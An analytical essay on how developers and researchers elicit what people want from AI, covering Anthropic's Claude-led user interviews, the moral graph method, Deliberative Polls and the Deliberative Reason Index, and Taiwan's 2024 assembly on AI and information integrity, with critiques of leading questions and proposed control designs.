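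Lack of time is part of the explanation. According to GitHub, handling duplicates alone can take the maintainers of a large project hours every week. One of Pagano and Bruegge's interviewees sometimes had to mark users' emails as read without reading them. Others couldn't reply to app store reviews because the store gave them no way to contact the reviewers. One company resorted to searching social networks for the reviewers' usernames.

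Developers don't always need to ask why a user wants a feature. If an existing feature does what the user needs, asking would only delay the answer. Developers closed four of the 50 requests because the feature already existed, and seven as duplicates. One Signal user wanted to know where the app put saved attachments, and other users explained how to find them. But a developer can close a request too early. Another Signal user asked for a way to save several images at once, and complained that the project had closed an earlier request for something similar without building it.

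Asking everyone for their reasons in advance takes less work. Seven of the 50 requests followed a structured template, and K C and colleagues found that these needed little clarification. They recommend making templates compulsory, with fields for the problem the user wants to solve and the behaviour they expect. But the people who chose to use a template may have been clearer writers anyway, so requiring one could help less than this result suggests. A template also records only what the person submitting the request wants. People who upvote it later don't fill in anything, so finding out what they want would mean asking possibly thousands of users follow-up questions.

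## Interviews that ask what lies behind a request

A chatbot can ask thousands of people follow-up questions in the time a developer needs to interview a few. Two projects have used chatbots to ask people why they want what they say they want. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 users of its Claude models about their hopes for AI. The Meaning Alignment Institute interviewed about 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should handle difficult questions, and linked their answers in a structure it calls a moral graph. OpenAI instead had people write down their criteria while they ranked a model's answers.

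### What Anthropic asked

Over one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to a version of Claude prompted to act as an interviewer. People in 159 countries answered, in 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 in *What 81,000 people want from AI*.

The interviewer asked a fixed list of questions and made up follow-ups based on the answers. Three participants posted their conversations online, as *Interview with Claude* (2025), *what the ai* and *anthropic research subject #80,508*, and all three follow the same plan. The interviewer asks what the person last used a chatbot for. It then asks what they would choose if they could "wave a magic wand" and have AI help with anything in their life, and what that would make possible. Later it asks about a time when AI came close to fulfilling the wish, and about ways of developing AI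 that would go against that wish.

Interviewers asked about purpose in different ways. One participant wanted help with the technical side of 3D modelling. The interviewer asked what larger hope lay behind that, and the participant said it would mean working on independent games far more often. Another wanted AI to do research, organising and planning. The interviewer asked what this would free them up to do, which assumes the goal was to make room for something else. The participant wanted to be like a conductor who can't play all the instruments.

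Neither answer differed much from the original wish. But Anthropic reports that many people who began with productivity named a different goal when the interviewer asked what being more productive would enable. For example, someone who wanted to automate emails turned out to want more time with family. A freelancer in Japan wanted to spend less mental effort on clients' problems and have more time to read books.

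A tally of first answers would put someone who wants to get home earlier in the same group as someone who wants to take on more clients. The same email tool might serve both, but only the first would welcome a feature that holds back work messages after six o'clock.

Anthropic's article doesn't report how many people changed their answer in this way, and readers can't work it out from the final totals, because some people counted under "time freedom" may have given that answer from the start. Others who first said productivity may have moved to a different category, such as financial independence.

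### One main hope per person

Claude also sorted the answers by each person's main hope. Professional excellence was the most common at 18.8%, followed by personal transformation (13.7%), life management (13.5%), time freedom (11.1%) and financial independence (9.7%). Four other categories had between 5.6% and 9.4% each, and 1% of people didn't express a hope.

Recording only one main hope per person loses some of the wants that the interview drew out. If someone hopes to leave work earlier, learn a language and start a business, only one of those hopes counts toward the totals. For worries, however, Anthropic let Claude give each interview several labels, and Claude found an average of 2.3 per person.

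Claude separately recorded whether people discussed certain benefits anywhere in the interview, which gives a rough idea of how much the single label leaves out.

| Main hope | Share of people | Related benefit | Share who discussed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Saving time | 50% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Learning | 33% |
| Financial independence or entrepreneurship | 18.4% | Economic empowerment | 28% |

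Half of the users brought up saving time, but it was the main hope of only one in nine. A developer who saw only the main hopes might conclude that the other users don't care about it. The two figures do measure different things, since people can discuss a benefit without hoping for it most, and many were describing what AI had already done for them.

The ranking also depends on how broad the categories are. With nine categories, professional excellence is the most common hope. But Anthropic notes that roughly a third of the hopes are about making room for life, by gaining time, money or mental energy. Life management, time freedom and financial independence together account for 34.3%, more than the 27.5% for professional excellence and entrepreneurship combined.

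Narrower categories would matter too. Within personal transformation, 24% wanted a partner to think with, 21% support with mental health, 8% help with physical health and 5% a romantic connection with an AI. These people have little in common as customers, and some might object to a product built for the others.

It's hard to say how accurately Claude chose the main hopes. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a second analysis of the interviews, warns that Claude's inferences about matters such as occupation could be wrong, because the interviewer often hadn't asked about them. It recommends confirming the findings with structured surveys. The warning applies less to people's hopes, which the interviewer did ask about.

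In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) had a language model label the reasons people gave for their political views in AI interviews. When the researchers checked 300 labels, 1.3% were clearly wrong and another 5.3% were doubtful. The model did much worse when it summarised many interviews at once and estimated how common each reason was. Among supporters of legal status for undocumented immigrants, it rated family and humanitarian concerns (actual share 13.5%) as highly prevalent and the lack of a criminal record (actual share 48.6%) as moderately prevalent.

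Claude categorised each conversation separately, which is closer to the task that went well. But picking the most important of several hopes takes more judgment than recognising a stated reason.

### When asking why hides the difference

Asking people about their purposes can also produce surface agreement, because people's larger purposes tend to be alike. Anthropic concludes that most of the hopes come down to wanting AI to help people live better, not simply work faster. Few people would disagree, but a developer can't use that conclusion to decide what to build.

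The 100 users who asked for "shorter answers" wanted three different things. If an interviewer asked what shorter answers would make possible, they might all say "saving time". The developer would then know that everyone wants to save time, but not what to cut. Asking users what they skip when they read an answer would separate the three groups.

Asking about purpose is more useful with the emails, because people differ in what they would do with the time. So an interviewer needs to know what decision the answers will inform. Asking about larger hopes can help a company decide what kind of product to build, but asking about particular cases is better for deciding how to change an existing one.

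### How the moral graph works

The moral graph, from *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), relies more on particular cases. People who vote for a statement such as "The AI should be fun" may not all hold the same value, so instead of counting statements, the researchers try to find out what each person pays attention to when making a choice.

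In one study, each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one was from a parent whose ten-year-old refused to do homework, and one asked what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 could ask what value the rule was meant to protect. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by that value, or about somebody they admired for it.

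GPT-4 turned the conversation into a "values card" with a title, a short instruction and a list of things to attend to. The "Igniting Curiosity" card, for instance, lists signs of genuine curiosity in the user and opportunities to guide the user towards their passions. A card leaves out anything that matters only as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it suits an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy would go on the card.

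Cards can distinguish between people who use the same word to mean different things. The researchers give three possible cards for honesty. One person attends to doubts about their own claims, another to how a listener might misread their words, and a third to whether what they say feels true to themselves. An assistant following the first card would add caveats to its answers, while one following the third might speak more bluntly.

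The next step is to merge cards that express the same value. A program searches for existing cards with similar lists, and a language model judges whether people following either card would attend to exactly the same things. The cards must also be about equally detailed, and their authors should be willing to accept the same wording. If there is a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents them, a useful check that is missing when feature requests are merged on a developer's judgment alone. In the study, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well.

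Participants then compare cards. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. By "wiser" the researchers mean that the new value makes the old one unnecessary in a given context, because it either clarifies what was important about the old value or balances that value against other concerns. If most participants agree, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context. For example, when a child lacks motivation, participants thought a person became wiser by moving from instilling discipline to sparking curiosity. They didn't think this about sparking curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment, so the graph has no arrow between those two.

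To pick the winning values for each context, the researchers use PageRank, a method designed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if other high-scoring values point to it. If participants judge B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, arrows run from A to B and from B to C. Each value starts with one point and passes 85% of its total (the usual setting) along its arrow. A has 1 point, B has 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85, and C has 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 ≈ 2.57. C comes first even if nobody has compared it with A. This assumes that judgments of wisdom carry over from one comparison to the next, which the researchers say needs more testing.

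So a value can win even if few people started with it. The researchers see this as a strength, because it lets people with relevant experience influence the result. In the 60 conversations where a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy", at 22%. As more votes came in, it rose towards the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. This example covers only one value in one scenario. The graph may help decide which values a model should follow, but it doesn't measure how many people want something.

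### What the study found

The researchers recruited 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Half of them finished within 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. It contained one small cycle, a loop of arrows in which each value counts as wiser than the one before, so none ranks highest.

In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their card had ended up in a fair place in the graph. The researchers also ran two groups of 300 people on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. The interviewed group gave higher ratings than the Polis groups on every question the researchers considered relevant to legitimacy.

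These ratings show that people accepted the result, but not that the cards captured what they wanted beforehand. Someone who has spent 15 minutes helping to write a card has reasons to approve of it. The Polis groups also did a different task, so it's hard to tell which part of the process made the difference.

Participants also saw a mixture of cards from their own scenario and from the other two, and chose the ones they thought it would be wise to apply in their own. They picked 38.2% of the cards from the same scenario and 38.3% of those from the others. The researchers take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. But if a card written about homework suits a question about abortion just as well, it may be nearly as vague as the statements it was meant to replace. The program had selected cards close to each participant's own value, which would also narrow the gap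 between the two figures.

The 2024 paper doesn't test the graph on users. The group was then training a model on a new, larger graph and didn't yet know whether people would prefer talking to that model.

### Whether a follow-up question can create a want

Both projects assume that the interviewer uncovers a reason the person already had. But someone who has never thought about why they want faster emails may invent a reason when asked. Time with family is an attractive reason to give, but it may have played no part in the original request.

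The interviewer may even supply the reason. In *Interview with Claude*, the participant wanted an assistant that would further their interests, passions and career. When asked about their larger hope, they talked about being organised, not forgetting things and having the groceries bought. The interviewer asked whether "the deeper goal" was to free up mental bandwidth for the work that mattered to them. The participant said yes, but went on to talk about having ADHD, finding life hard and wanting genuine help. The suggestion had some basis, since they had mentioned their career earlier, but the "yes" is weak evidence that meaningful work was the main thing they wanted.

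In a more troubling conversation from the moral graph paper, a participant first answered the question about abortion by saying that the girl shouldn't have one, because it would be murder. After asking several questions about the participant's own life, GPT-4 produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users follow their religious beliefs. The participant accepted the card only for Christians, explaining that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate the participant's own.

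GPT-4 replied that the card was specific to the participant and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, although the researchers intend the graph to shape a model's behaviour in general. The participant still said no. When GPT-4 asked once more, the participant answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and GPT-4 thanked them for submitting the value. The card shown in the conversation doesn't include that condition.

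This participant wanted ChatGPT to discourage an abortion, but the card could lead it to support one if the user's religion allowed it. The card records a consideration, meaning a belief or value that a person brings to a choice, but not the choice itself. The researchers argue that many conflicts over values are illusory because one side has offered a slogan instead of a value. But their definition of a value excludes rules and political positions, so some of the agreement in the graph comes from leaving out what people disagreed about.

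The conversation probably isn't typical. The researchers chose it because a language model had rated the participant's first answer as the most ideological for that question. They found that people with more ideological first answers felt just as well represented by their cards as everyone else. But a person can feel represented by a card and still want the outcome it leaves out.

An interviewer's expectations could also affect its questions. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a pilot with 1,250 professionals, for which researchers put their hypotheses about each group into the interviewer's instructions. The article doesn't test whether this influenced the answers.

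The opening question matters too. When Anthropic asked its users what AI could do in their own lives, only 9.4% mainly hoped it would transform society. In a survey that overlapped with the interviews, Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans to pick their top three hopes from a list of 17, and 48% picked curing diseases. The two groups differed in many ways, and survey respondents could choose three hopes while each interviewee got a single label, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the question. But it would be risky to take either result as the public's real priorities.

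### Evidence from an experiment

Austin and colleagues tested whether an AI interview changes what people say. In December 2024 they randomly assigned 2,243 people to five groups and asked them about two policies, raising tariffs and letting undocumented immigrants stay in the United States under certain conditions. The first group only answered on a seven-point scale. The second answered on the scale and then explained their answers in response to a fixed question. The third answered on the scale and then talked to an AI interviewer, the fourth had the interview before the scale, and the fifth had only the interview. After a set of questions about personality and politics, the researchers asked everyone about the two policies again.

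People who talked to the AI interviewer after giving their first answers wrote more than twice as many words as people who answered the fixed question, and gave about 0.7 more reasons on each issue. Compared with the group that had no follow-up, they were also 13 percentage points more likely to give a different answer the second time on immigration, and 8 points more likely on tariffs. The fixed question raised the rate by 6 points on immigration and 3 on tariffs, though the tariff increase could be due to chance.

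Answers also became slightly more extreme after the AI interview, by 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs, on a measure that could range from −3 to 3. When the AI interview came first, support for letting immigrants stay was 0.35 points higher on the seven-point scale than in the other groups, but views on tariffs didn't shift.

The order affected which reasons people gave. Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if they had chosen an answer before the interview, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if the interview came first. A researcher who counted these reasons as what supporters wanted would get different totals depending on which came first.

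This only partly supports the objection. Most people gave the same answer both times, so the interview didn't create most of their views. The interviewer also had instructions to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments, which could unsettle an opinion more than asking for reasons. But people have heard a lot about immigration, and their hopes for a new technology may be easier to sway.

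A changed answer isn't necessarily worse. Austin and colleagues say there is no clear way to tell whether the quick answer or the considered one is a person's true attitude. The moral graph's designers go further and treat learning as part of the purpose. In their study, 70.3% of participants said they learned something about other people's values. If someone realises during an interview that they care more about their family than their inbox, and still thinks so a month later, a company has good reason to take that seriously even if the question prompted the thought.

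There is little evidence on whether such answers last. In *anthropic research subject #80,508*, the interviewee reread the interview three months later and still wanted to be the conductor. But this is only one person, who could see the old answers and had liked the conversation enough to save it.

### What a control condition would look like

Anthropic could test the objection by randomly assigning users to four versions of the interview. All four would begin with the magic-wand question.

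| Group | What the interviewer does next |
|---|---|
| No follow-up | Moves on |
| Neutral follow-up | Asks the person to say more |
| Purpose | Asks what larger hope lies behind the wish |
| Suggestion | Proposes a larger hope picked at random, and asks if it is right |

Everyone would then divide 100 points among the same list of hopes, and do so again a month later. The list matters because it reminds everyone of the options. Suppose 10% of the no-follow-up group and 30% of the purpose group mention their families in conversation, but both groups give family time an average of 20 points. The question about purpose would then have helped people express a want they already had. If the no-follow-up group instead gave family time an average of only 10 points, the interview would have changed what people said they wanted, and the second round would show whether the change lasted.

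Comparing the purpose group with the neutral group would separate the effect of asking about a larger hope from the effect of thinking for longer. The suggestion group would show how often people accept a randomly chosen hope as their own. If they often do, their agreement with the interviewer's summaries is little evidence that the summaries are accurate.

Survey researchers already use parts of this design. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) compares people who get no follow-up with people who get one of two kinds. According to its online appendix, one kind asks people to confirm a category a language model detected in their answer, and the other asks them to elaborate or give a more relevant answer. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) compares four kinds of follow-up, and each participant gets only one kind.

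It would also help to reverse the question and ask people who began with family what more time at home would make possible. If many of them said it would leave them rested and better at their jobs, family would be no deeper a want than work, and the answer would depend mainly on where the conversation started.

The moral graph could use a similar check. Its designers acknowledge that GPT-4's biases may affect the stories, and they wrote the instructions to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. They could show half the participants a story about someone who moves from discipline to curiosity, and the other half an equally persuasive story about the reverse. If a majority of each half approved, the votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values. To test the interviews, they could have GPT-4 write one card from a participant's first answer and another from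 the whole conversation, then ask the participant which is closer to what they want ChatGPT to do.

Interview answers could also be checked against what people do. In Anthropic's pilot, 65% of professionals said AI mainly worked with them on tasks, and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. Anthropic's records of how people use Claude showed a nearly even split, 47% to 49%. The records cover different people, and users may rework an answer after the chat ends, so the professionals weren't necessarily wrong about themselves. A better comparison would follow the same people. For example, Anthropic could offer a setting that limits evening work to users who said they wanted time with their families, and see how many kept it on.

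For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic's privacy notice allows it to combine a person's responses across studies to see how their views change, and to compare interviews with summaries of how people use Claude. This could show whether the hopes people name in an interview last. Finding out whether the follow-up questions produced those hopes would require interviewing a comparison group without those questions.

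## Deliberative forums and Taiwan's 2024 alignment assembly

A chatbot interviewer can ask people for their reasons, but the people it interviews never hear each other's. In a deliberative forum, participants discuss a question before giving their final answers. Researchers survey them before and after the discussion, and some surveys cover reasons as well as choices, so researchers can check whether people who agree on what to do also agree on why.

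### How a Deliberative Poll works

Many forums follow a design called Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) describes the steps. The organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite everyone in it to spend a weekend discussing an issue. They send out briefing materials with arguments for and against each option. Participants talk in randomly assigned small groups and come up with questions for a panel of experts and policymakers who disagree with one another. Trained moderators try to make sure that everyone speaks, but they don't steer the group towards any option or consensus. At the end, participants answer the same questions as in the first interview.

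The random sample gives enthusiasts less influence than they have in a vote on a feature request, though people can still decline the invitation. The second survey records what people think after hearing the arguments, which a vote on Polis doesn't do. But neither survey has to include questions about people's reasons, so a Deliberative Poll can end with a large majority for a proposal and little record of why people support it.

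### A shared ordering without more agreement

List and colleagues tested whether discussion brings people closer together, using data from nine Deliberative Polls in which people had ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues. They measured agreement by squaring the share of people who put each option first and adding up the squares. The result is 1 if everyone has the same first choice and 0.25 if four options are equally popular. After discussion, agreement rose on only four of the 13 issues, and on average it fell by 0.046.

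The share of people whose rankings fit a common ordering of the options did increase. Suppose a town has to choose between coal, natural gas and wind power. Coal is the cheapest and dirtiest, wind is the cleanest and most expensive, and gas is in between. A person's ranking fits this ordering if they like the other options less the further these are from their favourite. The rankings wind-gas-coal and gas-coal-wind fit, but wind-coal-gas doesn't. Social choice theorists call rankings that fit "single-peaked". If everyone's ranking fits the same ordering, majority votes can't form a cycle in which wind beats gas, gas beats coal and coal beats wind.

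Across the 13 issues, the largest share of people whose rankings fit a single ordering of the options rose by an average of 10 percentage points. The biggest rise was in New Haven, where participants considered whether neighbouring towns should share their property-tax revenue. The options ran from full local control, through voluntary agreements and state incentives, to compulsory sharing. The share of people whose rankings fit this ordering rose from 52% to 80%, while agreement on the best option hardly changed.

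One of the Texas polls shows how misleading an early count can be. An electric utility asked its customers how to meet future demand. Before the discussion, 103 of the 149 people with a recorded first choice wanted new wind or solar plants. After a weekend of discussion, only 65 of 224 did, and 115 preferred conservation.

Discussion didn't always increase the share of rankings that fit a common ordering. On three prominent issues, including whether Australia should become a republic, the share fell slightly on average, perhaps because many people had already talked about them. On the ten issues with enough quiz questions to measure knowledge, the share rose by 15 percentage points among participants who scored well after the discussion and by 5 points among the rest.

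A shared ordering doesn't show that people share reasons. They may all have come to see the choice as a trade-off between cost and pollution, but List and colleagues point out that people can also copy the rankings of politicians they identify with. The effect was larger among well-informed participants, which suggests that copying wasn't the whole explanation, but even well-informed people can rank the options identically for different reasons.

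### Comparing reasons with choices

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) uses the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure that includes reasons. Participants sort about 20–40 statements from "most agree" to "most disagree". The statements cover both beliefs, such as whether a road damages a reef, and values, such as whether protected areas should be free of development. Participants also rank a short list of options. They do both tasks in private, before and after the discussion.

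The calculation goes pair by pair. For every two people, the researchers work out the correlation c between their ratings of the considerations and the correlation p between their rankings of the options. A correlation is 1 if two people put everything in the same order, about 0 if their answers are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. Each pair becomes a point on a graph, with c on the horizontal axis and p on the vertical axis. If the two people agree on the options exactly as much as they agree on the considerations, their point falls on the diagonal line where p = c. Otherwise, its distance from the line is

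|p − c| / √2

Suppose two people rank five plans for a road in the same order, except that they swap two neighbouring plans. The correlation between two rankings of n options is 1 − 6D/(n³ − n), where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here D = 1² + 1² = 2, so p = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Suppose also that their ratings of the considerations are almost unrelated, with c = 0.1, so they share hardly any reasons for their similar preferences. The distance is then 0.8/√2, or about 0.57.

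| Pair | Considerations (c) | Options (p) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar choices, unrelated considerations | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Similar considerations, unrelated choices | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Agreement on both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Disagreement on both | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The group's score depends on the average over all pairs. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, writes it as

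index = 1 − 2 × (average of |p − c|)

The index is 1 if every pair is on the line and 0 if the average gap is 0.5. Random answers also score about 0.

A group can score highly without agreeing. The pair in the last row disagree about everything, but they disagree about the plans as much as one would expect from their considerations. A low score doesn't necessarily indicate surface agreement, because the pairs in the first two rows are equally far from the line. Surface agreement is found in the pairs above the line, who agree more on the options than on the considerations. Even those pairs may have compatible reasons, so they aren't all cases of spurious unanimity.

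Researchers also disagree about whether agreement without shared reasons is a problem. Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007), in *The Ends of Deliberation*, treat matching reasons and choices as an ideal, and acknowledge that the pure form of this ideal rules out the incompletely theorised agreements that Sunstein defends. They accept that such agreements can work, but think the agreements may break down when the issue changes or people start to describe it differently.

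An earlier article, Dryzek and Niemeyer's *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), contains an example that supports their worry. Christians, followers of Kant and followers of John Stuart Mill can all endorse religious toleration for different reasons. But the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that they would arrive at different kinds of toleration, which would call for different actions in the disputes the principle is supposed to settle.

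### The Queensland road jury

The index rose most in a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia. In 2000, the jury's 12 members spent four days on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. They ranked five plans, from surfacing the road with bitumen to closing it. The index rose from −0.07 before the discussion to 0.49 after it.

The low starting score came from jurors who shared many considerations but backed opposing plans, not from surface agreement. Niemeyer and Dryzek report that the average correlation between two jurors was already 0.45 for their considerations but only 0.13 for their preferences. A count of first choices would therefore have made the jurors look more divided than they were.

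The researchers blame the public campaigns over the road. One side had stressed that erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs, and the other that local people needed it to reach the outside world. Jurors came to doubt both claims and grew more worried that the road would bring development into the forest. Two jurors ranked closing the road as their first choice before the discussion, and seven did afterwards. The average correlation between jurors' preferences rose to 0.72, but the average correlation between their considerations rose only to 0.52.

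A few jurors also agreed on upgrading the road, but for different reasons. People with one of the viewpoints that the researchers identified wanted the upgrade because they saw it as progress and didn't think it harmed the environment. People with another viewpoint wanted it because they thought the road was harming the reef and a better surface would reduce the run-off. Evidence that the road wasn't harming the reef would remove the second group's reason for the upgrade but not the first group's. When the jury began, one juror mainly held the first view and two mainly held the second. When it ended, nobody mainly held either.

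### Control groups and other forums

A jury of 12 can't establish much, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of taking a survey twice. A study in Uppsala, Sweden, dealt with the second problem by including a control group that only filled in the surveys. Niemeyer and colleagues report these scores:

| Uppsala group | People analysed | Index before | Index after |
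|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | 20 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Discussion after a briefing on how to deliberate | 22 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Discussion after the group set its own rules and did mindfulness exercises | 26 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The briefed group gained 0.19 and the group with its own rules gained 0.24, while the control group lost 0.12. In a later Australian forum on genome editing, the control group's score barely moved (0.43 to 0.45), while the participants' score rose from 0.34 to 0.47.

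The researchers found 19 forums with suitable data. The index rose in 16 of them, and the researchers estimate the average effect of taking part at 0.113. Forums that put more effort into building the group at the start, for example by letting participants agree on their own rules, tended to score higher, but longer forums did not.

These results cover 387 of the 722 participants, and those who completed the surveys may have been more engaged than the rest. All the forums took place in Western countries. Each used its own statements and options, so scores from different forums aren't strictly comparable. The index can also rise because people leave. In one forum, some committed climate sceptics left once they realised their views wouldn't prevail, and the score improved afterwards.

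The choice of statements limits the index in another way. If the survey leaves out a consideration that divides people, they will seem to share more reasons than they do. The line is also partly a convention, because a correlation of 0.5 over 40 statements may not represent the same amount of agreement as 0.5 over five options.

### Whether participants simply conform

People in a group may adopt the majority's view just to fit in, but Niemeyer and colleagues argue that this should lower the index, because people would move towards the same option without coming to share considerations. They add that participants fill in the surveys privately, so they gain nothing by pretending to agree. They also find that pairs of participants who still disagree about both the considerations and the options move closer to the line.

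The argument that conformity lowers the index doesn't work for pairs that start below the line, as the Queensland jurors did on average. If they had copied each other's preferences and kept their own considerations, the correlation between their preferences could have risen from 0.13 to 0.45, which would have raised the index. The actual changes look rather similar, since agreement on the plans rose by 0.59 and agreement on the considerations by only 0.07. By the end, jurors agreed more on the plans than on the considerations, as one would expect from conformity.

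This doesn't prove that the jurors conformed, because they also changed their minds about the reef and access. But the rise in the index doesn't rule out conformity. The researchers say people in many of the other forums also agreed more on considerations at the start than their preferences reflected. The evidence on pairs who still disagree is more convincing, because conformity should have made those people agree.

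In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analysed two larger forums, both online Deliberative Polls held with the technology company Meta, one about the metaverse and one about generative AI. They measured how far participants kept their positions relative to each other. If everyone drifts towards the group's average, the people who were most in favour of a proposal at the start will still be most in favour at the end. Participants' relative positions changed more than those of control groups on 97% of the questions in one poll and 93% in the other.

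That is hard to explain as a uniform drift towards the middle. But people could also change places because only some of them follow a confident speaker, and the measure doesn't record their reasons.

### Language models in place of people

Forums take a lot of time and money, so an organiser might want to simulate one. Flechtner ran 1,980 trials with groups of five AI agents on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had covered. The agents' discussions were about as respectful and well argued as people's, but their opening answers were only about a third as varied. The index rose by about 0.03 when the agents had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies.

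In a smaller test on three topics, Flechtner gave the agents personas based on real participants' answers. The personas made the agents more varied than people, but the index still didn't rise. Newer models have since overtaken those tested, which included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but agents that start with similar views are a poor way to discover how much people's wants differ.

Language models can also help real groups find wording to agree on. The best-known system, the Habermas Machine, drafts a statement, collects participants' reactions and revises it. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Flechtner argues that this preference can't show whether participants reasoned their way to common ground or the system found wording acceptable to all of them. In the second case, the agreement would be superficial, and a government would still have to find out what people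 wanted from the statement.

### Taiwan's assembly

As Liu (2024) explains in *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs started a project called Alignment Assemblies with international organisations to give people more reliable AI systems. The ministry commissioned National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University to hold an online assembly, run as a Deliberative Poll, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on March 23, 2024. The assembly consulted the public on how large platforms should use AI to improve "information integrity", a phrase that can cover anything from catching forged videos to citing good sources.

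The ministry sent 200,000 text messages to random mobile numbers and received 1,760 valid responses, according to its report on the *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*. From these respondents, the organisers selected people to match the population by sex, age and region. Of the 447 people who took part, 436 completed both surveys. Around 88% had a college education, so the group was far from typical in that respect.

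The organisers divided participants into 44 groups, 12 of them made up of people who work in digital industries. Everyone had a handbook with arguments for and against the proposals and watched two short videos. The groups met on Stanford's platform, which manages speaking time automatically, and each chose two questions for a panel of eight experts. The whole event took one afternoon and covered four topics:

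- whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision
- how platforms should use AI to help people analyse threats to information integrity
- how platforms should use AI to help users maintain it
- how platforms should use AI to raise standards

Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 in both surveys, and the ministry counted a rating of 6 or more as support. It published the share of participants who supported each proposal after the discussion, and most of the changes from the first survey. Subtracting the change from the final share gives the support before the discussion.

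| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-regulation or supervision** | | |
| Platforms bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government bears primary responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government imposes heavy fines for harmful use of AI | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government suspends AI systems that break the standards | 90.4% | 83.5% |
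| **Analysing threats** | | |
| Platforms use new technology to detect AI-generated content | about 86% | about 89% |
| Platforms make users label AI-generated content | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Platforms detect and label AI-generated posts automatically | 92.8% | 88.4% |
| Platforms notify users who saw misinformation and correct it | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Platforms offer training to users who often see misinformation | not given | 75.0% |
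| **Maintaining integrity** | | |
| The national AI evaluation centre tests models for information integrity | not given | 87.9% |
| Platforms' AI draws on diverse sources | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| Platforms' AI relies mainly on internationally accredited information | 86.6% | 83.7% |
| Platforms suspend users who seriously break the standards | 91.8% | 86.9% |
| **Raising standards** | | |
| Platforms disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content and data | 83.1% | 55.6% |
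| Platforms show users how to recognise sources and AI-generated content | 92.0% | 82.7% |
| Platforms make it easy to report content and to appeal | 90.3% | 81.9% |
| An independent civic group oversees fact-checking | 83.7% | 79.4% |

Support fell for 14 of the 17 proposals. It rose slightly for two, using new technology to detect AI-generated content and testing models for information integrity, the second of which went from an average rating of 8.14 to 8.19. Most of the falls were small, and without a control group it is hard to tell whether the discussion caused them. The exception is disclosing algorithms, which lost the support of more than a quarter of the participants.

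### What the recommendations keep and lose

The ministry condensed the results into three recommendations: stronger rules and standards for AI, platforms using AI to help people recognise misinformation, and clear ways of evaluating AI systems. Few people would object to any of these in general terms, but that also makes them hard to act on.

The first recommendation mentions a tension over who should be in charge. The ministry reports that some citizens wanted platforms to raise their own standards in response to public feedback, and that there was also a call for strict government standards and large fines. The survey shows broad support for both kinds of responsibility rather than two camps, with 85.3% saying platforms should bear primary responsibility and 86.2% saying the government should. These shares add up to 171.5%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 71.5% of participants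 agreed with both statements.

Those people can't all have meant that one side should lead alone. Some may want platforms to write the rules and the government to step in when they fail. Others may want the government to write the rules and platforms to carry them out. Still others may only mean that both should do more. All three groups could rate both statements highly, but they would react differently to a law that let platforms set their own standards.

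The organisers framed the discussion as a choice between self-regulation and supervision, but survey respondents could support both without saying how to combine them. If they had also ranked three or four specific ways of dividing the work, the ministry would know which had majority support.

The recommendations also leave out the sharp fall in support for disclosing algorithms, although it was the largest change in the survey. They call for openness about the criteria used in regulation and evaluation, which is different from disclosing algorithms. They also report that citizens leaned towards giving every user an anonymous digital ID, but the ministry doesn't state the level of support.

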